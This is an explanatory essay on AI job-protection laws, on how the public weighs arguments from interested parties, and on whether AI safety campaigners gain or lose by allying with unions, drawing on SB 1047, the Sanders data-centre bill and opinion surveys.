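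The rule's effect largely depends on what counts as handing over the work. If a lawyer may start from an AI draft and check it carefully, the rule mainly protects clients and courts from invented citations. If the lawyer has to write the document personally, clients will pay for hours that AI could have saved. In the wills example, if a will counts as core work, the strict reading would ban the $150 will that AI drafts and a lawyer checks. People would have to choose between paying $400 and using a chatbot's will that no lawyer has seen.

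The strict reading would not benefit all lawyers either. Those who charge fixed fees would lose a chance to work faster, but junior lawyers who do much of the drafting would keep more of their work.

### How the laws compare

| Law | Who is covered | What it mainly preserves | Who probably bears most of the cost | Does it bar AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Employees of most employers | Managers' discretion | Employers | No, but a person must review some decisions |
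| SB 951 | Workers in mass layoffs, relocations and closures | None of the three; it provides information | Employers and the state | No, it requires disclosure |
| AB 1883 | Public and private employees | None of the three; it protects privacy | Employers | Yes, for two kinds of surveillance, with exceptions |
| AB 1979 | Licensed clinicians and their patients | Clinicians' discretion | Health providers | Probably not, if clinicians can use their own judgment |
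| SB 928 | State university faculty | Pay and access to a lecturer | Taxpayers and students | Yes, as a replacement for faculty |
| AB 2148 | Public school staff and pupils | Access to a person | Taxpayers | Yes, as an employee or contractor, but not as a tool |
| AB 1609 | Customers of large companies | Access to a person | Those companies' customers | No, but a person must be available |
| Limits on lawyers | Lawyers and their clients | Lawyers' discretion and possibly pay | Clients | Yes, for core legal work |

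These laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the entries on cost are predictions. Researchers may eventually get a good test of AB 1609 by comparing prices and waiting times at companies with revenue just above and just below its $500 million threshold.

Rules that reserve work for people are likely to deprive the public of more as AI improves, because the alternative to a required lecturer or lawyer gets better. The layoff notice in SB 951 takes about the same effort to write however capable the software is. Legislators therefore have more reason to set a review date for SB 928 and the limits on lawyers than for SB 951.

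New Jersey's proposed FAIR Act would combine many such rules in one law. The state's AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, is campaigning for it and stresses that it does not prohibit AI. FAIR Act NJ's *AI is changing the workplace* (2026) lists human responsibility for hiring and firing, audits of AI systems, limits on productivity quotas and a ban on AI surveillance of off-duty workers. California's SB 947 covers discipline and firing but not hiring.

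The New Jersey bill would also give public employees a say when AI threatens their jobs and make sure they are offered retraining and displacement benefits. This would help them adjust without reserving their old jobs. But it would leave out private-sector workers, who make up most of the workforce.

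## How the public judges arguments from people with jobs to protect

Unions usually present laws like these as good for both the public and their members. For example, the Communications Workers of America, whose members include customer service agents, sponsored California's right to reach a human agent. A self-serving claim can be true, but a listener who cannot check it has reason to give it less weight.

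### Why listeners discount an interested speaker

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that therapy chatbots are dangerous, and a therapists' association then warns that they are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the effect the warning should have:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if chatbots are dangerous ÷ chance of the warning if they are safe).

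Before the warning, the odds that chatbots are dangerous are 30 to 70. To update them, multiply by the ratio of the warning's probability if chatbots are dangerous to its probability if they are safe. An independent researcher would seldom issue the warning if chatbots were safe, so the ratio is high. The association would probably issue it either way, because its members would lose income to safe chatbots as well as dangerous ones, so the ratio is close to 1.

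| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if dangerous | Chance of warning if safe | Listener's new estimate that chatbots are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Therapists' association | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Someone who would always warn | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The association's warning barely changes the listener's mind, but it gives the listener no reason to think the chatbots are safer. It would do that only if the association were more likely to warn about safe chatbots than about dangerous ones. A listener who thinks "they would say that" and concludes that the chatbots must be fine is mistaken.

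An admission against interest is much more informative. If the association declared chatbots safe whenever it did not warn against them, that declaration should cut the listener's estimate of danger from 30 percent to about 10 percent. Real admissions can be hard to recognize. The New York bar committee's request that legislators cover fewer professions in the chatbot bill may not be one, because lawyers would probably have been on the shorter list too.

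A therapists' association has jobs to protect, which is a reason to discount claims it asks people to take on trust, but not arguments they can check. Suppose it publishes a randomized trial in which chatbot users had twice as many crises as patients who saw a therapist. Other researchers can check the method and count the cases, so the trial is nearly as informative as if a university had run it. Some discount remains, because the association might have run five trials and published only the one with the worst results for chatbots.

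AI companies' claims deserve the same scrutiny as those of workers with jobs to protect. A company that sells a therapy chatbot would probably call it safe whether or not it was. When both sides have money at stake, a listener learns more from evidence that neither side could easily fake.

### Experiments on self-interest and persuasion

Psychologists have found that people tend to discount arguments that serve the speaker's own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) showed participants a news interview with either a criminal or a respected official, who argued for stronger or weaker courts. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites the experiment as evidence that people trust speakers who have nothing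 to gain.

In a 1978 experiment, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons to distrust a speaker. His background may have given him a one-sided view, or he may be telling his audience what it wants to hear. Students read a speech that attacked a company for polluting a river. The speech persuaded them more when they believed the speaker had a business background, or was addressing the company's supporters, than when they believed he was an environmentalist addressing other environmentalists. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning cites the study to explain why audiences may discount an expert witness paid by one side's lawyers.

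Both kinds of distrust could affect a union leader who warns about AI at a rally. He has spent his career among the workers at risk, and the crowd wants to hear that their jobs matter. He would probably be more convincing if he told the same crowd that AI does some of their work well.

Some people pay less attention to the speaker. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more when they read six arguments, regardless of the speaker's likability. Likability did affect people who expected to discuss a different topic. Likability differs from self-interest, but the result suggests that a legislator who has to debate a bill will examine the arguments more closely than a customer with $15 at stake.

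Distrust may also wear off. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources but later tended to forget the source and accept the material. Later researchers have reproduced this delayed effect only under certain conditions, so campaigners could not count on it.

Studies of real elections show that an interested group can inform voters who do not trust it. Arthur Lupia (1994) surveyed Los Angeles voters about five competing California ballot measures on insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the industry favoured, voted much like well-informed voters. Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny (2009) ran a field experiment in two close Pennsylvania races in which a liberal group had endorsed the Democrats. Republicans who paid little attention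 to politics took the endorsement as a reason to vote against the Democrats. A union's support for an AI law could likewise win over some voters and put off others, depending on whether they think the union shares their goals.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Protective rules often have both sincere and self-interested supporters. Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors must close that day. The Baptists provide a public justification that the bootleggers could not offer themselves.

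Yandle wanted to explain why governments so often choose expensive rules. He had assumed that regulators did not understand economics, but when he began reviewing their proposals in 1976, he found that many understood it quite well. He also found that companies sometimes feared losing costly rules. He concluded that regulators minimize their own costs, including those of enforcement and mistakes, so they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone. Industry and labour, he wrote, want protection from competition and "from technological change".

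Rules that require a human in a role appeal to regulators partly because they are easy to check. An inspector can see immediately whether a driverless truck has a person in it, but working out whether the truck is safe enough without one takes data from millions of miles of driving. A regulator who wants to avoid that difficulty may therefore require a person in the truck, even if a safety standard would serve the public better.

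Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could cause a disaster. The bootleggers are people who would profit from rules that shut out their competitors, such as the heads of established AI companies. He also counted as bootleggers people paid by universities, think tanks or activist groups to criticize AI. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the American banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew larger.

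Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so by his own standard he has a stake in keeping regulation light. He accepted that questioning people's motives is not enough and that one must also answer their arguments on the merits. He answered some of them, but he also called concern about AI risk a cult.

The bootlegger-and-Baptist pattern reveals little about whether a rule is good. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by an economist who worked on regulation under several presidents, finds the pattern universal. If nearly every rule has both kinds of supporter, finding a bootlegger behind one should hardly change anyone's opinion of it. Makers of smoke alarms gain from laws that require them, but the alarms still save lives. Yandle described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

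The theory is more useful for examining the details of a rule, because the two groups want slightly different things. Baptists want people to drink less on Sundays, while bootleggers want them to drink just as much but buy their alcohol illegally, so a Baptist would also want the police to go after bootleggers. With AI therapy, someone who cares only about patients should be willing to allow software that passes a demanding safety test. Someone who mainly wants to protect therapists' income would oppose any test that software could pass.

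Legislators can separate the two aims, as the New York State Senate largely did when it narrowed its chatbot bill to impersonation. Any supporters who lost interest after that change may have wanted to protect jobs, but they may also have believed that customers who know they are using a chatbot can still get dangerous advice.

### Which jobs Americans would reserve for people

If the public already agreed that certain jobs should stay human, it would matter less whether anyone trusted the workers in them. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School looked for such agreement by surveying 2,357 American adults, who each rated about ten of 940 occupations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that participants rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it was and then for AI that did the job better than people at lower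 cost. Comparing the two ratings separates objections to AI's performance from objections of principle, which should remain however good AI gets.

Most objections to automating occupations were about AI's performance. Participants supported automating 30 percent of occupations with current AI and 58 percent with better and cheaper AI, according to the abstract in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). They still opposed automating about 12 percent of occupations because they thought it was morally wrong.

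| Occupation | Moral repugnance of using AI, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in government agencies | 5.62 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so small differences, such as the one between clergy and childcare workers, mean little. But the gap between therapists and file clerks is far too large to be due to chance.

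The result for therapists suggests that the bans on AI therapy have public support that does not depend on therapists' own arguments. But some of these occupations hardly need legal protection, because few congregations would hire a chatbot as their minister and few fans would pay to watch machines play football. A ban matters more for therapy, because some patients would choose a chatbot if they could.

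People are unsure about a large group of occupations that fall between those they would automate and those they would never automate. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) gives bakers, sports medicine physicians and nuclear reactor operators as examples. It also reports that 94 percent of respondents favoured using current AI to assist people at work, so a rule that lets professionals use AI has much wider support than one that forbids it.

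Friis and Riley also found that the occupations the public wants to shield tend to pay more and to employ more White and female workers. A legislature that followed public opinion would therefore tend to protect people who are already better off.

People who already object to AI may be harder to persuade. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most people do not oppose the use of AI, but most who do would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. This is compatible with the large shift Friis and Riley found, because many people who do not yet support automating a job may just be unsure whether the software works.

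These answers do not necessarily show support for a legal ban, because someone can prefer that a job not be automated without wanting the law to forbid it. Friis and Riley also did not ask participants about their own jobs, and Riley warns in the article that SUFE carried that people may become less comfortable with automation once it starts.

### What people think of unions and their own prospects

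In Gallup's *Record-High 47% Want Unions to Have More Influence*, a poll from August 2026, 71 percent of Americans approved of unions, up from a low of 48 percent in 2009. More people wanted unions to have greater influence (47 percent) than less (23 percent). Among people who did not belong to a union, the split was 44 to 24 percent, so the support does not come only from members.

The *2026 Labor Day Fact Sheet* (2026) from EPI, a think tank close to the labour movement, reports that 60 percent of Americans think the decline in union membership has been bad for the country. Membership is nevertheless near a modern low, according to Axios' *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* (2026).

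The support is partisan. Among Democrats, 73 percent wanted unions to have more influence, compared with 19 percent of Republicans, and Democrats accounted for the whole increase since 2023. A slim majority of Republicans approved of unions, but 49 percent wanted them to have less influence. A union's endorsement of an AI law might therefore put off Republicans who don't object to the law itself.

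People can approve of unions without believing what unions say about AI. Many may like unions because they fight for their members, and could discount a union's warning about driverless trucks for the same reason. Neither Gallup nor Friis and Riley asked whether protecting jobs from AI is selfish. Their results suggest that most Americans do not resent workers for organizing but would not keep most jobs human for the workers' sake. Gallup's question was about unions, but much of the protection against AI comes from professional associations, which people may judge differently.

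People may become more sympathetic to workers seeking protection as they begin to fear for their own jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in four countries, found that 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI or other automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. An office worker who expects to lose her job might see a truck driver's campaign as her own, or she might equally resent paying more for deliveries to protect his job when nobody is protecting hers.

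Campaigns against automation may start with less public sympathy than campaigns against offshoring or foreign labour. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book of experiments that predates ChatGPT, reports that people reacted less negatively when technology displaced workers than when employers replaced them through offshoring, outsourcing or temporary foreign labour. Those reactions could have changed now that technology threatens office jobs as well.

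### What people support and what they buy

People who tell pollsters that a job should stay human may still choose the machine when they are paying. In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (2023), Marc Andreessen argued that people resent high prices as consumers and new technology as producers, and told them to "pick one." He blamed rules such as occupational licensing for the rising prices of health care and education, and predicted that similar rules would keep AI out of most of the economy.

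People already use AI for some protected work. Many litigants without a lawyer seem to draft their filings with chatbots, and passengers in several cities ride in Waymo's cars despite drivers' protests. This does not prove that support for protecting lawyers and drivers is insincere, because the supporters and the customers may be different people, and someone who cannot afford a lawyer is not really choosing software over a person.

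A person can support a ban on an AI service and still buy it without being inconsistent. Suppose a woman wants will-writing to remain a human profession. If she pays a lawyer $300 more than the software would cost, she keeps perhaps one lawyer busy for an afternoon and has no noticeable effect on the profession, whereas a ban would bind every buyer. She can sensibly buy the cheaper will and vote for the ban, just as someone can drive to work and vote for a petrol tax.

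Her vote does not show that the ban is worth its cost. In the wills example, keeping AI out cost everyone together $240 million a year, or roughly 90 cents for each of about 260 million American adults. The ban would be worthwhile if the average adult valued having human will-writers at more than that, apart from the quality of the wills. Asking people only whether they support a rule cannot establish this. Telling them the price would help, although many people will say they would pay a dollar for almost any good cause, and there could be hundreds of such rules.

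The opposite problem arises when surveys ask about one occupation at a time. In a hypothetical economy with 100 occupations of equal size, automating any one of them would save every person $300 a year, but each worker in it would lose $40,000 and find no other job. If people think only of their own finances, 99 percent will support automating each occupation. But if all 100 are automated, everyone saves $30,000 and loses $40,000, ending up $10,000 worse off.

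Andreessen would reject the premise because he argues that cheaper goods create demand for new kinds of work. If displaced workers did find new jobs at similar pay, the losses would largely disappear and the 99 percent would be right each time. If they did not, public support for automating most occupations could be sincere and still lead to a result almost nobody wanted. It would be better to survey the same people about their own job, other people's jobs, and all of them together.

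## What alliances with unions do for wider concerns about AI

If people discount a union's warnings about AI because its members have jobs to protect, they may also discount anyone who campaigns with the union. This matters most to AI safety campaigners, who want to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of human control over AI. They have far fewer supporters than unions do, so an alliance could give them political strength, but it might also make them somewhat less credible.

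### Three strategies for AI safety campaigners

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst and now a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, predicted in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* in February 2025 that AI would soon start displacing workers. He saw three ways for safety campaigners to respond.

| Strategy | Possible gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ally with workers and firms that AI threatens | Strong support for slowing AI down, especially if voters turn against tech companies | Officials who favour AI stop listening |
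| Ally with the people building AI | Influence on those now in power, without having to win a larger political fight | A backlash against AI hits safety measures too |
| Stay out of the fight | A hearing from both sides | No politician cares enough to pay the cost of a safety law, and one group that takes sides can spoil the neutral image of the rest |

Leicht also warned that concern about jobs could crowd out other issues in AI policy. Voters notice when people around them lose work and vote accordingly, and politicians have long promised to save jobs. When the White House hosted the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, reporters repeatedly asked about employment.

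By 2026, concern about jobs had not crowded out other AI issues in American state legislatures. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* examined three years of state AI bills and found that they dealt especially with child safety and schools, and that most of the labour bills were modest. In a Fox poll it cites, at most 1 percent of respondents named AI as the country's most important issue. That could change quickly if unemployment rose.

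Leicht did not recommend any of the three strategies in that essay, but he has since become more critical of broad alliances. In *AI & Jobs*, also from 2025, he argued that fear for jobs might not produce support for regulating AI, because Republicans could promise blue-collar work on AI infrastructure instead. That September, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he predicted that a mass movement would drift towards whatever motivated its members most and would make real public support look manufactured. He wrote that 99 senators voted down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws because they believed the public opposition was genuine.

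He did not rule out working with labour, though. He preferred narrow groups that each speak credibly for one constituency, such as workers or artists. In a 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he still opposed an indefinite pause in AI development but thought a modest, coordinated slowdown might work. He also expected many professions to lobby for exemptions from automation and doubted the exemptions would last.

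### The case for an alliance

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, propose using anger over lost jobs to press for a lasting international ban on frontier AI research, meaning work on the most capable models. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one may come too late. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss, and labour movements can mobilize people in many countries at once. A ban that workers demand to save their jobs would also protect everyone from dangerous AI.

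This plan conflicts with protecting occupations. Sterri and Skjelbred think that gradual job losses would not cause enough anger, so in the short run campaigners might have to oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income. They write, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." A union seems very unlikely to agree to an alliance on those terms.

Sterri and Skjelbred raise several objections to their own plan. Sudden unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or increase the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities. AI might become dangerous before it had displaced many workers, although they expect investors to demand profitable products along the way. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent automation would struggle to lead workers against it, so one group would have to speed automation up while another built the coalition.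 The plan, which is now published, would probably fail if workers found out about it.

Another problem is that angry workers might not ask for a ban on research. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht predicts that 10 percent unemployment would lead to limits on *deploying* AI, because people would mainly object to its sudden spread. Unions' demands so far, such as a safety driver in every truck or a human agent on the phone, fit his prediction because they limit how companies use AI but don't restrict research. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves consider a ban on deployment dangerous, because developers could keep improving their models in private and release them all at once when the ban ended.

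Other advocates of an alliance simply want more people on their side. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 essay, describes a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew a couple of hundred people at most. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with other groups. The essay also cites a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety, in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. These advocates argue that if safety campaigners cannot draw large crowds alone, they should join people who are already worried about work, children or data centres.

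People can worry less about catastrophe than about work and still want safety laws. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* reports that Californians favoured SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risks, by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording the bill's supporters and opponents had agreed was fair. But politicians have little reason to fear losing votes over the worry that people rank last, and unions could supply some of the missing electoral pressure.

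### Allies with different aims

Members of a broad coalition can share a slogan but disagree about what they want. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) urges organizers to campaign against the concentration of corporate wealth and power. It also tells them to avoid "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence", but many safety campaigners consider superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, the main reason to campaign.

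The disagreement could affect legislation. A rule that kept driverless trucks off the road would help truck drivers, but it would not stop a company from developing a dangerous model and using it internally, where thieves could steal it or the company could lose control of it. In *Press Play To Continue*, from spring 2026, Leicht argues that safety campaigners would have less power than the other members of an anti-AI coalition, so they would lose out whenever negotiators made trade-offs.

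Suppose a safety bill has a 10 percent chance of passing without allies. With union backing and some added job protections, its chance rises to 40 percent, but negotiators strip out the safety rules 70 percent of the time when it passes. The chance of getting the safety rules then rises only slightly, to 12 percent. If negotiators strip them out 80 percent of the time, that chance falls to 8 percent, and the alliance has hurt the safety campaign even though the bill is four times as likely to pass.

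Cooperation is safer where both sides want the same rule for their own reasons. SB 1047, for example, would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies. In the forum discussion *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, one contributor points out that the job security in a typical union contract could make AI workers more willing to raise safety concerns. Another doubts that unions would put the public first, citing dockworkers' and police unions.

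An alliance could also make safety laws look like plain hostility to technology. After SB 1047 failed, the policy analyst Dean Ball urged safety campaigners not to form an "unholy alliance with the unions" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). He wrote that the actors who had supported the bill disliked AI in general, and that some dismissed the risk of catastrophe. He was giving his impression of more than a hundred people and had not surveyed them.

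Campaigners who favour a broad movement often point to climate activism, whose many factions agree on limiting global warming. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also discusses Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads. The public disliked its tactics, but researchers at Social Change Lab say it drew attention to home insulation and so helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht doubts that radical AI campaigners could help moderates in this way, because moderate politicians reject a pause altogether rather than wanting a gentler version of it.

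### The actors' union and SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, and made them liable for disasters if they failed to do so. Its supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, with 160,000 members, and the service workers' union SEIU, with nearly 2 million, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). SAG-AFTRA's letter to Governor Newsom discussed cyberattacks and bioweapons. It also mentioned fake pornography and stolen likenesses, which hurt its members but were not what the bill was about. Astral Codex Ten thought the letter read as though the union would support almost any law against AI, but a later open letter showed more specific interest in existential risk.

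The bill passed the State Assembly by 49 to 15 and the State Senate by 29 to 9. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several large investors opposed it. The Verge reports that prominent opponents warned of companies leaving California, China taking the lead in AI, and harm to open-source software. According to Astral Codex Ten, many opponents also accused the bill's supporters of self-interest, but they were accusing large AI companies that supposedly wanted to hold back their competitors, not the unions.

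Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not mention unions or protectionism. Astral Codex Ten dismisses his stated reasons and suspects that wealthy donors influenced him, though its account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill. Neither explanation attributes the defeat even partly to the unions.

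SAG-AFTRA had more success with its own bills. On September 17, twelve days before the veto, Newsom signed legislation at the union's Los Angeles headquarters to protect actors from unauthorized digital copies, according to KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024). SAG-AFTRA says one law requires performers' informed consent to such copies and another protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. In his veto message, Newsom praised the legislature for other proposals on current risks, including disruption to the workforce. He could evidently give the union much of what it wanted without accepting the safety bill. This fits the worry that politicians will settle for rules about jobs, but it is a single case, and the union's bills probably cost AI companies much less than the safety bill would have.

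Some reporters noticed the actors' stake. The Daily Dot wrote that performers had a "vested interest" in outlawing deepfakes, and that the actor Mark Ruffalo mentioned both stolen jobs and terrorist attacks in his appeal to Newsom. Nothing in these accounts suggests that this affected the veto.

### Senator Sanders, the unions and data centres

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of large data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* explains that the halt would last until Congress passed a set of laws. These would have to require the government to review AI products before release, which safety campaigners want, but also prevent job displacement and require union labour.

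In April, leaders of many of the country's biggest unions appeared with Sanders, who hoped they would help him press Congress for the moratorium. According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the auto workers' union said the working class had to get its fair share of the profits. None of the remarks Axios quotes from the event concerns superintelligence or extinction.

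Moderate Democrats such as Senators Warner and Fetterman rejected the bill within hours of its introduction, calling it "idiocy" and "China First", according to Leicht. Those labels accuse it of helping a rival country, not of protecting union jobs. The bill has made little progress in Congress, especially among members who do not want to slow AI down (Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*).

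Two critics came closer to alleging protectionism. In Asterisk, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge called the bill's conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and warned that it could turn AI safety into a left-wing issue. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* argues that local campaigns against data centres succeed because they are neither progressive nor conservative, and that the bill's emphasis on labour displacement and redistribution could lose this advantage. Safety campaigners also worry about allies other than unions, and *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* focuses more on the risk of being associated with environmental complaints that its author considers wrong.

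These predictions are not evidence of a backlash. A bill to stop data-centre construction would have met fierce opposition even without union support, so we can learn little about the alliance from the bill's poor reception. The bill also won some sympathy from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator. A reader of Purser's article defended the bill as a way to introduce people who worry about jobs to other risks from AI.

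### A declaration and a super PAC

Another alliance in 2026 was harder to dismiss as left-wing. Unions, a conservative think tank and public figures as far apart as Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One of the priorities was "Keeping Humans In Charge", which could mean a person in every cab to a truck driver and a ban on superintelligence to a safety campaigner. Such broad wording makes a declaration easy to sign, but the signatories would have to agree on what it means before anyone could write a bill.

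Opponents of the wider AI safety movement mostly call its members "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and other tech interests accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The alleged beneficiary is an AI company rather than a union, as it was with SB 1047.

Unions and tech workers also back the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Around the alliance's launch, Blavity reported that the group had raised about $5 million and hoped to raise at least $15 million more. Its industry-backed rival, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million. Shaunna Thomas, one of the alliance's leaders, said that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector. That language could put off even Republicans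 who have nothing against unions.

The Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 supporting Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate whom Leading the Future has criticized. Blavity mentions no accusation that the alliance was protecting jobs. Two other groups that campaign for AI safety also supported Bores, so his result could not show whether union backing helped or hurt him.

### How to test whether the association does harm

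The claim that AI safety campaigners have lost support by allying with unions rests on anecdotes and commentators' predictions. Researchers also have few alliances to study. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* (2026) says that almost no major AI safety organization has worked on building coalitions.

A survey experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers would show everyone the same safety bill and the same warning from an independent scientist, but randomly vary what else people read:

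- Group A reads nothing about unions.
- Group B also reads that a truck drivers' union is campaigning, separately, for a human driver in every truck.
- Group C reads the same as Group B, and also that the union has endorsed the safety bill.
- Group D reads the same as Group B, except that an environmental group with similar politics has endorsed the bill.

If Group B trusted the scientist less than Group A did, the union's campaign would be reducing trust in other people's warnings even without an alliance. If Group C supported the bill less than Group B did, the endorsement itself would be reducing support. A similar drop in Group D would suggest that people were reacting to left-wing politics and not to job protection. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a drop of 5 percentage points. They should also look at Democrats and Republicans separately, since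 an endorsement that attracts one party and repels the other could leave the average unchanged.

A survey would miss the money and the calls to legislators that unions can provide. To measure their effect, researchers would have to compare similar bills with and without union support, accounting for how unions choose which bills to back. They could also follow bills that combine safety rules with job protections and record which parts remain after negotiations.
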